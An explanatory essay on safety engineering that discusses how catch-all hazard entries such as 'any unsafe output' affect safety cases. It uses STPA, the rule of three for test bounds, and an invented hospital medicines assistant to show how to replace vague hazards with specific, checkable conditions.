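# Catch-all hazard categories: when a complete hazard list is too vague to use

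## What a hazard list is and why it has to be complete

A hazard list is the set of dangerous conditions that engineers commit to addressing when they analyse a system's safety. Builders of aircraft, railways, medical devices and chemical plants draw one up early in a project and base most of their later safety work on it. They turn the entries into design rules, then test the system against those rules. Some AI developers have begun to work in a similar way. A condition missing from the list is left out of this work, so reviewers eventually ask whether the list is complete.

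An analyst can easily make a hazard list complete by adding an entry such as "any unsafe output" or "other", because no hazard can then fall outside the list. An entry that makes a list complete by its wording is a *catch-all category*. How useful it is in a safety analysis depends on how the analysis uses hazards.

### Losses, hazards and the edge of the system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that works from the outcomes people want to avoid down to the unsafe actions that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on the method uses *loss* for what different industries call accidents, mishaps or adverse events. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, which can include pollution, a failed mission or a leak of private data as well as death and injury. These stakeholders choose the losses before the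 analysis starts, for instance by listing what they value, such as a usable fleet or a supply of electricity, and counting the loss of each as an outcome to avoid.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in some worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. What counts as a hazard therefore depends on where the analyst draws the line between the system and its environment. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an airline's view of an airport includes check-in counters and taxiways, while a shopkeeper's includes shops and customers. For safety work, they advise drawing the *system boundary* around the parts that the designers have some control over.

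Their example of a nuclear power plant shows why. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city lies nearby and the wind blows towards it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, but they can control the release. So the release is the hazard, the wind and the city are part of the environment, and the deaths are the loss. The words "worst-case" matter because a release is still a hazard on a day when the wind carries the material out to sea and nobody may come to harm.

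A hazard has to be a state that the designers never want the system to enter. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify, even though it could lead to a loss in a bad enough environment, because flying is what the aircraft is for.

A hazard also differs from its causes. Brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator are all possible causes of the same hazard, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Analysts who start from a list of broken parts tend to look only for broken parts, and some accidents involve none. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals, which was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above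 the surface. A hazard such as "the spacecraft reaches the ground too fast" would have covered this accident whatever its cause, whereas a list of component failures would have missed it.

### From a hazard to evidence

Once analysts have stated a hazard, they can invert it almost mechanically to get a *requirement*, a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do (Leveson and Thomas call it a "constraint"). In their example, the hazard that aircraft violate minimum separation standards becomes the requirement that aircraft must satisfy them. A second requirement is that if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Neither requirement prescribes a particular device, because choosing one this early could rule out a better solution. Analysts tag each hazard with the losses it can lead to and each requirement with its hazard, so a reader can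 trace any requirement back to the harm that justifies it.

Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, follow the chain from hazard to evidence for a simplified train door controller. One hazard is that the train departs with open doors, so the doors must stay locked while the train moves, and the train must not be able to move while they are unlocked. The engineers find that a broken optical sensor together with faulty infrared sensors could defeat these requirements, and they change the design to use more robust sensors. To finish the chain, they need evidence that they identified the right requirements for the change, that they implemented them, and that the result passed verification. Someone reading a test report at the end of this chain can tell which hazard it relates to.

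### The hole that does not show

A *safety case* gathers such chains into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Safety cases are now common in rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine and defence.

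A safety case is usually organized hazard by hazard. Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* gives a simple example for a control system. The top claim is that the system is safe. One of the two claims beneath it is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all *identified* hazards. Below that is a claim for each hazard: that the first has been eliminated, that the second will occur with a probability below one in a million per year, and that the third will occur with a probability below one in a thousand. Evidence such as a fault tree analysis is at the bottom.

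The top claim is about the system, but the claim below it covers only the hazards that somebody identified, so it supports the top claim only if nobody missed a hazard that matters. That missing premise is the *completeness claim*. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, reproduces a later version of the same diagram that states it in a note beside the argument: "All hazards have been identified". The diagram marks the note as an assumption and gives no evidence for it. Graydon also discusses a similar argument for an insulin pump, and observes that inferring the pump's safety from the separate hazards would be invalid if the list were not complete and correct.

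Hawkins uses an insulin pump to show how a gap in a hazard list can go unnoticed. The pump delivers controlled doses, and its hazard log has three entries: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the patient gets an infection from the pump. Each hazard has its own claim in the safety argument, and the diagram looks finished. Then a report from earlier pumps reveals another hazard, an allergic reaction to the materials. None of the three claims was wrong, but the argument had no place where the allergy could have appeared as an open problem, since hazards outside the log, as Hawkins puts it, "will not be addressed in the safety case".

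The older insulin pump argument that Graydon discusses, by Hawkins and colleagues, has five hazards, including allergic reaction and electric shock. The three-entry log is simplified for teaching, but a reader who had only the shorter diagram could not tell that two hazards were missing. Hawkins and colleagues support the completeness claim separately, with an argument about the process the team used to make the log and a procedure for users to report new hazards once the pump is in service. This gives a reviewer grounds for confidence in the list, but not certainty.

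After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the aircraft's safety case and concluded that it "missed the key dangers" (quoted in Hawkins). He also found it full of errors, so omissions were only part of the problem.

AI safety cases also depend on a complete hazard list. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides the claim that an AI system is safe into claims about separate domains, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It adds a side-claim that this breakdown is adequate, meaning that no major domain is missing and that the combined risks are still acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a trial safety case for a coding agent. The case's top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over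 the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. That probability covers harm by any route, so harm by an unlisted route counts toward it as much as harm by a listed one. The case is unfinished, and its developers do not claim that the agent is ready to deploy.

### Two catch-alls and one broad hazard

Catch-all categories come in two forms. One is the *recursive hazard*, which uses the word it should explain. Leveson and Thomas give "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as an example. The hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means for this system, so an entry that contains the word is circular. Leveson and Thomas report that some analysts who wrote such entries struggled with the rest of the analysis and missed important cases.

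A *residual category* consists of whatever the other entries leave out, like "Other" at the bottom of a form. Goemans and colleagues use a more careful one in their safety case template, which divides cyberattacks into conventional attacks and novel ones, meaning those that do not resemble any known attack. Every possible attack must be one or the other, so the two categories are complete by definition. Since developers may be unable to test a model for attacks nobody has foreseen, the template addresses novel attacks through monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the safety case if something new turns up.

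A residual category shrinks as the list grows, because each new entry takes something out of it, but a recursive hazard such as "unsafe flight" stays the same size, since it still includes everything the more specific entries cover.

A hazard can be very broad and still name a condition. "Aircraft airframe integrity is lost" covers metal fatigue, a bomb, a mid-air collision and causes that nobody has yet imagined. An inspector could still look at the aircraft and tell whether its structure had held, without first deciding whether the flight had been unsafe. An intact aircraft that rolls off a taxiway has not met this condition, so that hazard needs its own entry. If an observer can tell from an entry what to look for, the entry is a *named hazard*, however many causes it covers.

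### Why analysts reach for a catch-all

A hazard list has to be complete partly because regulations can require it. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the company responsible for an oil or gas installation in British waters must demonstrate in its safety case that "all hazards with the potential to cause a major accident have been identified". Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explained in its guide to the earlier 2005 regulations that a company must submit its safety case for acceptance, and that operating an installation without an accepted one is an offence. A reviewer's question about the list can therefore delay operations worth a great deal of money.

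The 2015 regulations are milder than the quoted phrase suggests, since they require a company to address only what it can reasonably be expected to address when it submits the case. An honest answer to the reviewer would therefore explain how the company searched for hazards, whom it asked, and what it will do if it missed something. That answer takes pages and invites more questions, whereas a catch-all takes one line and always lets the company answer yes, because its wording makes the list complete whatever the facts about the system.

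Good analysts also have a more respectable motive for writing vague entries. They know that they miss things, and a vague entry can feel like a way of admitting it. Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the system-level list to about seven to ten hazards and grouping entries if it grows longer, while the reviewer wants nothing left out. An analyst trying to satisfy both could easily write "unsafe flight", a phrase Leveson and Thomas concede is tempting because it sounds dangerous.

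### An invented example: the medicines assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its patients an AI assistant that answers typed questions about their medicines, such as whether to take a tablet with food or what to do about a missed dose. The assistant is a large language model with access to the patient's prescription record, and it replies in everyday language. It cannot prescribe anything or alter a prescription.

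The analysts first have to decide what the system is. The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide to using STPA on software, cautions that software alone does not typically lead to losses, because the harm depends on the setting in which it runs. For example, a wrong sentence about a dose injures nobody until a patient acts on it. The analysts of the invented assistant therefore draw the boundary around everything the hospital's team controls, which includes the model and its instructions, its access to the records, and the process for passing a question to a pharmacist. The patients, their illnesses, and anyone who might read a reply over a patient's shoulder are part of the environment. In the worst case, a patient follows the reply immediately without asking anyone.

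The hospital and its patients settle on two losses: injury to a patient and disclosure of private data. The team's first hazard list has a single entry, "the assistant gives any unsafe output", which the team traces to both losses. This is a recursive hazard. If a reviewer asks whether the list covers a wrong dose, a reply that reveals another patient's prescriptions, or any danger they think of later, the answer is always yes.

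## What a catch-all hazard proves in a safety case

The hospital team in the invented example can always tell a reviewer that its hazard list is complete, because the list includes "any unsafe output." To judge how much that claim supports the safety case, the reviewer can write out the safety argument step by step and look for the step that needs evidence. The steps are easier to tell apart with a residual category, so we start there.

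### Complete by definition

Suppose analysts have named n hazards, H1 to Hn, and add a residual category R, which they define as everything else that leads to a loss. Their argument runs:

1. Every hazard of the system is one of H1 to Hn or belongs to R.
2. Each of H1 to Hn is rare enough.
3. R is rare enough.
4. Therefore the system is safe enough.

"Rare enough" means that the probabilities add up to no more than the limit the stakeholders have set.

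The first line needs no evidence, because R contains every hazard that the analysts did not name. It would hold even if the hospital's team had listed only "the assistant replies in Latin" and "other".

Without R, the analysts need the completeness claim to get from "each of H1 to Hn is rare enough" to "the system is safe enough". A missing hazard matters if it could help push the total over the limit, so the claim amounts to saying that the hazards outside the list are, taken together, rare enough. Those hazards are R. Adding R therefore makes the first line of the argument true by definition and moves the completeness claim to the third line, where it needs the same evidence under a new name.

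Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, shows this burden by rewriting the control-system example whose diagram had only an unsupported note that all hazards had been identified. He turns the note into an explicit assumption, "The only system hazards are H1, H2, and H3". He points out that assumptions are logically ordinary premises, because "if A, then P implies C" is equivalent to "if A and P, then C". He therefore supports this one with its own step in the argument. The evidence for that step is a description of the hazard analysis, and the analysts have to explain why they believe their method finds all the hazards.

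Rushby's assumption requires R to be empty, which is more than the argument needs. "R is rare enough" allows a few unlisted hazards as long as they seldom occur. This is an advantage of a residual category, because hardly anyone could defend the claim that no hazard is missing. But the analysts still need some reason to think the unlisted hazards are rare, and the obvious one is that they searched well, which Rushby also asks for.

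In the literature on safety arguments, a *defeater* is a reason an argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the premises are true. In eliminative argumentation, which builds confidence by removing defeaters one after another, analysts can mark an inference "Is OK" if it is a tautology, because nothing can undercut a tautology.

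Dividing hazards into named ones and "other" qualifies for that mark. A list of named hazards alone does not, because a reviewer can undercut it by saying "you have missed one". Once the analysts add R, the "other" category, the reviewer can still make the same objection, but it is now a rebutting defeater against the claim that R is rare enough.

### A sub-claim that repeats the top claim

When n is zero, this argument has no named hazards and its only category is "any unsafe output". The catch-all R then contains every hazard, and the whole safety case is the claim that R is rare enough.

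Suppose the hospital wants at most 1 harmful answer in 10,000, counting an answer as harmful if it creates a hazard. The top claim is that the assistant meets this target. Beneath it, the team needs a claim for its only hazard, which is that the assistant gives an unsafe output at most once in 10,000 times. Unless "harmful" and "unsafe" mean different things, these are the same claim. The inference from one to the other is valid, but anyone who doubts the top claim will doubt the lower one just as much, for the same reasons.

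*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes circularity in a checklist of defeaters for AI developers to look for in their own arguments. The circularity in its example is harder to spot than in the hospital's. A developer cites a test as evidence that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but the people who built the test had assumed that AI systems lack it. The hospital's team could make a similar mistake if its testers defined "unsafe" by looking at the dangers the team had already dealt with, because almost every answer would then pass.

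In their checklist, Barrett and colleagues also recommend that the developer add an explicit completeness claim wherever a step in the argument depends on having identified all the relevant cases, as it does with a hazard list. Critics can then defeat the claim by finding a single overlooked case. A catch-all makes the completeness claim true by definition, so critics can't defeat it this way and have to know to look at the claim about R instead.

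### Eight named hazards and a remainder

Suppose the team now names eight hazards. One is that the assistant states a wrong dose, another that it reveals a different patient's prescriptions, and a third that it tells a patient to stop a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Say the team has good evidence that each hazard occurs in at most 1 answer in 100,000. The probability that an answer involves at least one of them is then at most 8 in 100,000. This holds even if the hazards overlap, because an answer that is dangerous in two ways counts only once.

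The hospital's target of 1 in 10,000 equals 10 in 100,000, so 2 in 100,000 remain for "other". The team has to show that the hazards it has not thought of occur, in total, at most once in 50,000 answers.

That figure is what was left in the budget, not an estimate. If the team found two more hazards and bounded each at 1 in 100,000, nothing would be left for "other", although the assistant would be no more dangerous and the team would know more about it. The upper bounds are probably well above the true rates, and each new hazard uses up its full bound from the budget. To make room again, the team would need tighter bounds on the hazards it has named.

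### The rule of three

The team has design arguments for the hazards it has named, but it cannot design against dangers it has not identified, so the natural alternative is to test. Suppose testers draw n questions independently and at random from a source that resembles real use, put them to the assistant, and find no harmful answers of a kind not on the list.

If the true probability of such an answer is p, the chance of getting n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the harder it is to believe in a clean run. The usual convention is to take as the upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

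(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3% (more precisely, 2.95%). The 95% describes the procedure's reliability. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95% of such sets of n tests would include at least one failure.

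To bound "other" at 2 in 100,000, the team therefore needs 3/n to equal 2/100,000, which means running 150,000 tests without a harmful answer. If testers find one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 237,000 tests in total with no second failure. In practice the team will want to fix the fault, and because that changes the assistant, it has to start counting again.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, explains why the count of passed tests has to restart after a failure. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures along the way don't count. The evidence has to be N successive tests without a failure, and no other failures.

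Even 150,000 clean tests may be too few, because the final argument combines nine bounds, one for each named hazard and one for "other". If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 45%. To keep that chance to 5%, the team would need about 99.4% confidence in each bound, which for "other" means some 260,000 clean tests. Barrett and colleagues had the same problem with a small piece of an AI safety case. It had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the top-level claim.

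Aviation faces a much worse version of this problem and has a way to deal with it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that it would take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years, to support a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers need far less testing because they start with strong grounds for confidence. With no other information, n hours without critical failures give only about an even chance that the next n hours will also be free of them. But if engineers were already 95% sure that the system had no critical faults, the same n hours would let them expect about 10n more hours without a critical failure.

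In this account, prior confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. The hospital's team has something like this for its eight named hazards but very little for "other", because nobody has analysed what is in it. Years of uneventful use of a similar assistant elsewhere might help, provided somebody there would have noticed any harm.

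### A judge for harms nobody has described

Someone has to decide whether each of the 150,000 answers is clean. Engineers call the method for deciding this a *test oracle*. For a wrong dose, the oracle could be a program that compares the answer with the prescription record. For "other", the best instruction is something like "flag anything else that could injure a patient or disclose private data". A pharmacist who spent one minute on each answer would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. In that minute, she would also have to notice dangers that a team of analysts with a method and plenty of time had failed to list.

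If she recognises only a share s of the harmful answers in "other", the chance that a test reveals one falls from p to s × p, and the bound weakens from 3/n to 3/(s × n). The effect is severe:

| Share of "other" harms the judge recognises | Chance of a clean run of 150,000 if "other" is exactly at its limit | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 150,000 |
| Half | 22% | 300,000 |
| One in ten | 74% | 1.5 million |
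| None | 100% | No number is enough |

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that evidence must distinguish a claim from its negation. If the judge recognises none of the harms in the "other" category, the tests will find none, whether those harms are rare or common, so no number of tests is evidence that they are rare.

The team could try to measure s by planting harmful answers among the tests and counting how many the pharmacist catches. But it can plant only the harms it can describe, and her score on those may not predict how well she would catch the rest.

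She will also wrongly flag some harmless answers. If she does this for one in 1,000, the run will produce about 150 false alarms. If "other" is exactly at its limit, only about three genuine cases will be mixed in with them, and someone will have to sort the genuine cases from the false alarms.

A judge who reads one answer at a time will also miss some harms. Bloomfield and Rushby require an argument over hazards to consider them "both individually and in combination". Suppose the assistant correctly tells a patient to take one medicine at breakfast, and a week later correctly says the same about a second medicine, but the two interfere with each other. Each answer would pass on its own, but the combination is dangerous, and it falls under "other" unless the team has named it.

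The argument for trusting the tests also depends on a complete list. Bloomfield and Rushby sketch an argument that a test process is sound because the oracle and the procedure are sound and the software tested is the software people will use. They add a side-claim that nothing else threatens the process, and this claim needs support from something like a hazard analysis. Engineers who rely on testing to avoid arguing that a hazard list is complete must therefore argue that a list of threats to the tests is complete. That list is shorter, though, and they can reuse it across systems.

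### When a catch-all can carry an argument

Some catch-alls can do real work in a safety case. There seem to be two ways for this to happen:

- People can recognise the category's members when they meet them, and the tests represent real use.
- One safeguard works against every member, whatever its cause.

A harm is easiest to recognise when it has an obvious sign. For example, a program can compare each reply with the hospital's records and flag any text from another patient's file, whether the cause was a bug, a manipulated question or something nobody has imagined. But once the team can write down such a sign, the entry is a named hazard and no longer a catch-all. A catch-all is a reasonable thing to test against for the remaining harms, which an expert would recognise but could not have described beforehand.

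If the hospital really had a judge who could recognise every kind of harm, though, it could test the top claim directly instead of testing "other" separately. By the rule of three, 30,000 answers without harm would bound the total rate of harm at 1 in 10,000, which is a fifth of the tests that "other" needs. Designers would still need the named hazards to know what to prevent, but the statistical argument could replace them all with "any unsafe output".

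The test result would be good enough only for the kind of use that the testers sampled. Imagine that 1 question in 50,000 comes from a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, and that the assistant gives every such patient a harmful answer. That adds 2 in 100,000 to the total, so "other" is still within its budget. A run of 150,000 tests would include about three of these questions on average, and has a 5% chance of including none. An acceptable average doesn't protect these patients, so the team has to set a separate target for them and test with their questions, which it can do only if it has already thought of them.

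A biased sample can mislead however large it is. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat during the Second World War to decide where to add armour. The engines had the fewest holes per square foot. Abraham Wald, a statistician, saw that the count left out the planes that had not come back, and advised putting armour where there were no holes. The hospital would make the same mistake if it took its test questions from the complaints file, since a patient who comes to serious harm may never connect it with the assistant, or may be unable to complain.

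The rule of three does not hold for deliberate misuse, because it assumes that questions arrive at random, whereas an attacker looks for the one wording that works and then uses it repeatedly. A wording that ordinary patients would type once in ten million questions could make up most of an attacker's questions. Testers should hire people to attack the assistant, but if they fail to break it in two weeks, there is no clear way to convert that result into a failure rate per answer.

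The hospital may also start prescribing a new medicine, open the service to children or install a new version of the model, and the clean run is then evidence about a situation that no longer exists. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an oracle that engineers validated on the previous version of a system, before the requirements changed "a little". They conclude that, without further evidence, the old validation does not support the oracle now.

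The other way to make a catch-all work is to ensure that every hazard in it has to pass through a single point that the team controls, so that the team doesn't need to recognise each one. Suppose the hospital's record system opens only the file of the patient who has signed in. The assistant then cannot disclose anyone else's file, whatever goes wrong inside the model, and the team can argue this from the design of the record system without listing the causes. The safeguard works the same way however rare the failure is. An attacker can still get round it by signing in as somebody else. And if the hospital later lets the assistant email carers, private data could also leak by email, and the team must make the argument again.

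Such a point is much harder to find for injuries. Every injury requires a patient to read an answer, so a pharmacist could check each answer before it goes out, but she can stop only the harmful answers she recognises. The team could restrict the assistant to quoting approved leaflets, which would rule out invented advice, but an accurate passage can still harm a patient it doesn't apply to. Switching the assistant off prevents injuries of every kind, but only after somebody has noticed a problem.

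Barrett and colleagues extend the cyberattack safety case by Goemans and colleagues, in which novel attacks form the catch-all. In their hypothetical version, the developer claims it can detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. One supporting claim is that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, but attackers try hard to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Another is that the company will shut the system down when its emergency protocol requires it, but a company under pressure might not. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in the three supporting claims at 60%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 43%.

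They conclude that monitoring for unknown hazards will usually be open to doubt itself, since nobody can be sure of detecting something new. One option they suggest is to rely more on resilience, with an argument that the resilience is sufficient, but they do not develop that argument. It would have to show, as with the patient records, that the protection does not depend on knowing what has gone wrong.

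### The case for writing "other" anyway

An analyst could reasonably reply that a residual category is there to show reviewers that the list is incomplete, as every hazard list is. A list that stops after the eighth hazard still relies on an assumption about what was omitted, but leaves it unstated. People also tend to underestimate what they have left out, so an "other" entry may help by prompting them to ask what is missing.

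In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest completing any weak step in an unfinished safety case with a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence, as a constant reminder. In one example they list two specific doubts about a statistical model, then add a third claim called "other doubts" because they are not sure the list is complete. They want each step of an argument to be logically watertight so that all the uncertainty ends up in claims that need evidence, where a reviewer can see it. A residual category makes uncertainty visible in a hazard list in the same way, and in that respect including one is better than leaving the uncertainty unstated.

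But they intend the placeholder to be temporary. For rough calculations during development, they suggest giving an unsupported side-claim a confidence of 1%. If confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidences beneath it, one unsupported "other" category limits it to 1% at most. The rule that Barrett and colleagues describe is just as strict. If investigators can neither refute nor confirm a doubt, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim.

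A developer may instead accept a doubt as a residual risk and deploy the system. This requires someone to assess how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. As Barrett and colleagues observe, nobody can do that convincingly for unforeseen hazards.

The team has to put some evidence under "other", and usually the best it has is the record of its search for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Barrett and colleagues would add critics from outside the organization, since people who build a system tend to look for reasons to think it safe. They mention a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

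The team would need this record even if it had never written "other". The record won't yield a figure like 2 in 100,000, but it can show whether that figure is believable. If outsiders search hard for a month and find nothing new, the team has some reason to think little remains to be found, but if they find three new hazards in the first week, it should assume there are more.

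## Writing a broad hazard as specific conditions to prevent

The entry "any unsafe output" leaves no gaps, but the hospital's team cannot design against it, and showing that such outputs are rare would take an implausible amount of testing. The team can make the list usable by replacing the entry with specific conditions and then looking for gaps between them, since even a list of well-worded hazards can miss something.

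### Wording a hazard

Leveson and Thomas turn their definition of a hazard into three criteria: it must be a state of the system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent. They also give analysts a formula:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

In the example hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards," "aircraft" is the system, the violation is the unsafe condition, and the tag listing the losses is the link.

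A catch-all can satisfy this formula. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" has a system, something that looks like a condition, and an obvious link to loss of life. Leveson and Thomas therefore also tell analysts to avoid ambiguous or recursive words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental". "Unintended" and "accidental" depend on what somebody meant, which an observer usually cannot see. The same handbook's list of hazards for military aircraft instead uses "uncommanded detonation", which an investigator can check against a record of the commands. This wording leaves out a detonation that a pilot commanded by mistake, but the list has a separate entry for friendly fire and collateral damage.

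Banning words such as "unsafe" is easy to get around, because "harmful", "inappropriate" and "problematic" are just as circular. A better test is to invert the hazard into a requirement, as analysts already do, and see whether an engineer could use it. The hazard of aircraft violating minimum separation passes, because an engineer can look up the standards, work out how much warning a pilot needs, and compare radar tracks with the limit. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" fails, because it becomes "aircraft must not fly unsafely", which adds nothing to what everyone agreed on before the analysis.

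Some hazards are only partly specific. "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" becomes "aircraft must not come too close", which is no use as it stands. But the condition is about a distance, and engineers can add the figure once they know how fast the aircraft taxis and how quickly it stops. Leveson and Thomas leave similar gaps in their own requirements, for instance that deceleration must occur within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing. Adding a figure to "unsafe flight" wouldn't make it usable, because it isn't clear what the figure would measure.

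Another of their examples, "Nuclear power plant releases dangerous materials", is circular if "dangerous" means "able to cause a loss". The word needs a definition from outside the hazard analysis, such as a regulator's list of substances with a limit for each, so that an inspector can measure a release and compare it with the list. In an appendix, Leveson and Thomas word the hazard as a release of radioactive materials, which an instrument can detect. This is clearer, but it leaves out any poisonous chemicals on the site. It also includes the small amounts of radioactive gas and water that plants discharge in normal operation, so it still needs a limit.

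Inversion can also show that a clearly worded hazard is the wrong one. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a shorter manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, analyses an autonomous machine that carries goods around an industrial site. One hazard is that the machine moves when people are nearby, and the direct inversion is that it must not. Berger instead requires that its movement "shall not cause safety risk to people nearby", which is circular again. Berger probably avoided the direct inversion because workers on foot share the site, and a machine that stopped whenever anyone was near would deliver little.

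If the hazard rules out moving near people, it is badly written, because moving near people is part of the machine's job. Adding a distance would fix it. Berger puts the stopping distance at full speed on dry asphalt at about 15 metres, but this changes with speed and surface, so the team could write "the machine is closer to a person than its stopping distance". The matching constraint, that the machine must stay at least its stopping distance from people, lets it creep past them and makes it keep further away on ice.

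### Eight named hazards for the medicines assistant

The team at the invented hospital can now replace "any unsafe output" with specific conditions to prevent. In the table, "the assistant" means everything inside the system boundary, so a pharmacist's reply counts as the assistant's, just as the model's does.

| | The assistant... | Loss | How an observer could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | states a dose outside the safe range for that patient | Injury | Compare the dose with the hospital's formulary, its reference list of medicines and doses |
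| M2 | misidentifies a medicine | Injury | Compare the name in the reply with the pharmacy's record of what it supplied |
| M3 | calls a medicine suitable when it is contraindicated (the patient has a condition that rules it out) or interacts with another the patient takes | Injury | Look up the medicine against the patient's conditions and other prescriptions |
| M4 | advises stopping a medicine the patient needs | Injury | Check whether the doctor who prescribed it has ended the prescription |
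| M5 | fails to send an emergency to emergency care | Injury | Compare the patient's message with the hospital's list of emergency symptoms |
| M6 | uses another patient's record | Injury, disclosure | Compare the record it opened with the patient who signed in |
| M7 | discloses a patient's data to somebody else | Disclosure | Compare the recipient with the people the patient has authorised |
| M8 | gives a method of self-harm | Injury | A clinician reads the reply against written criteria, such as whether it names a lethal quantity |

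M1 contains the word "safe", which would make it another catch-all if the formulary didn't fix the range for a patient's age, weight and kidney function before anyone reads a reply. M8 is the weakest entry because two clinicians could apply the same criteria and disagree.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses numbers to define four hazards for the AI Clinician, a research program that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. One hazard is giving more than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute to a patient whose mean arterial pressure is above 95 mm Hg.

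Because the conditions were stated in figures, the researchers could count how often decisions met them. In hospital records covering 984,269 decisions, doctors had met one of the four conditions about 2.2% of the time, and the program's recommendations did so 6% less often. The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that met one of the conditions, which brought its rate down to 1.9%, or 12% below the doctors'. They could not have penalized an "unsafe recommendation" without first deciding which recommendations the term covered. The comparison used old records, and some doctors may have had good reasons for their decisions that the data did not capture.

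Numerical limits can be disputed. Doctors disagree on where low or high blood pressure begins, so Festor and colleagues repeated the original comparison across a range of limits. The program made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors for three of the hazards, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges that its definitions of safe and unsafe advice could be called subjective, because sepsis has no agreed correct treatment. Its scenarios used advice that most clinicians would reject, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors checked them.

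A limit also excludes cases that fall just below it. A program that gave slightly less than 0.65 micrograms to a patient with very high blood pressure would not meet the condition, though a doctor might be just as alarmed. Trying several limits, as the researchers did for blood pressure, shows how much the result depends on the limit chosen.

The hospital's team can turn M1 directly into a requirement that any dose the assistant states must lie within the formulary's range for that patient. A program can check this before the patient sees the reply. As with aircraft separation, the team adds a second requirement that if an out-of-range dose does reach a patient, the service must detect it and a pharmacist must contact the patient before the next dose is due.

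M5 is harder. The team writes that if a patient describes a symptom on the emergency list, the reply must begin by telling the patient to call an ambulance. Testers can check this by sending messages about each symptom in the words patients use. But if the doctors left a symptom off the list, the assistant can meet the requirement while M5 occurs. The team still has to make the list complete, although doctors can review a list of symptoms much more easily than a promise to avoid unsafe outputs.

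### Splitting on a condition and its opposite

The wording test does not show whether eight hazards are enough. Analysts can divide a broad hazard in several ways that make gaps less likely, but each way rules out gaps only under certain assumptions.

The simplest way to divide a broad hazard is to split its cases into those that meet a condition and those that do not. This leaves no gaps if the condition is clear enough to decide every case, but the second group is often only a catch-all for everything else.

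Splitting a broad hazard on several conditions at once gives more usable entries. Leveson and Thomas divide a radiation therapy hazard, "wrong dose", by whether the patient, the dose and the location are each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. One is the correct treatment. The four with the wrong patient share a single entry, and the other three each have their own, so the list covers every incorrect combination.

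However, the broad hazard also mentions timing, and none of the four entries does. The entries don't cover a patient who receives the right dose in the right place a month late, unless the reader counts timing as part of the dose. Splitting each attribute into right and wrong covers every case only for the attributes that were included.

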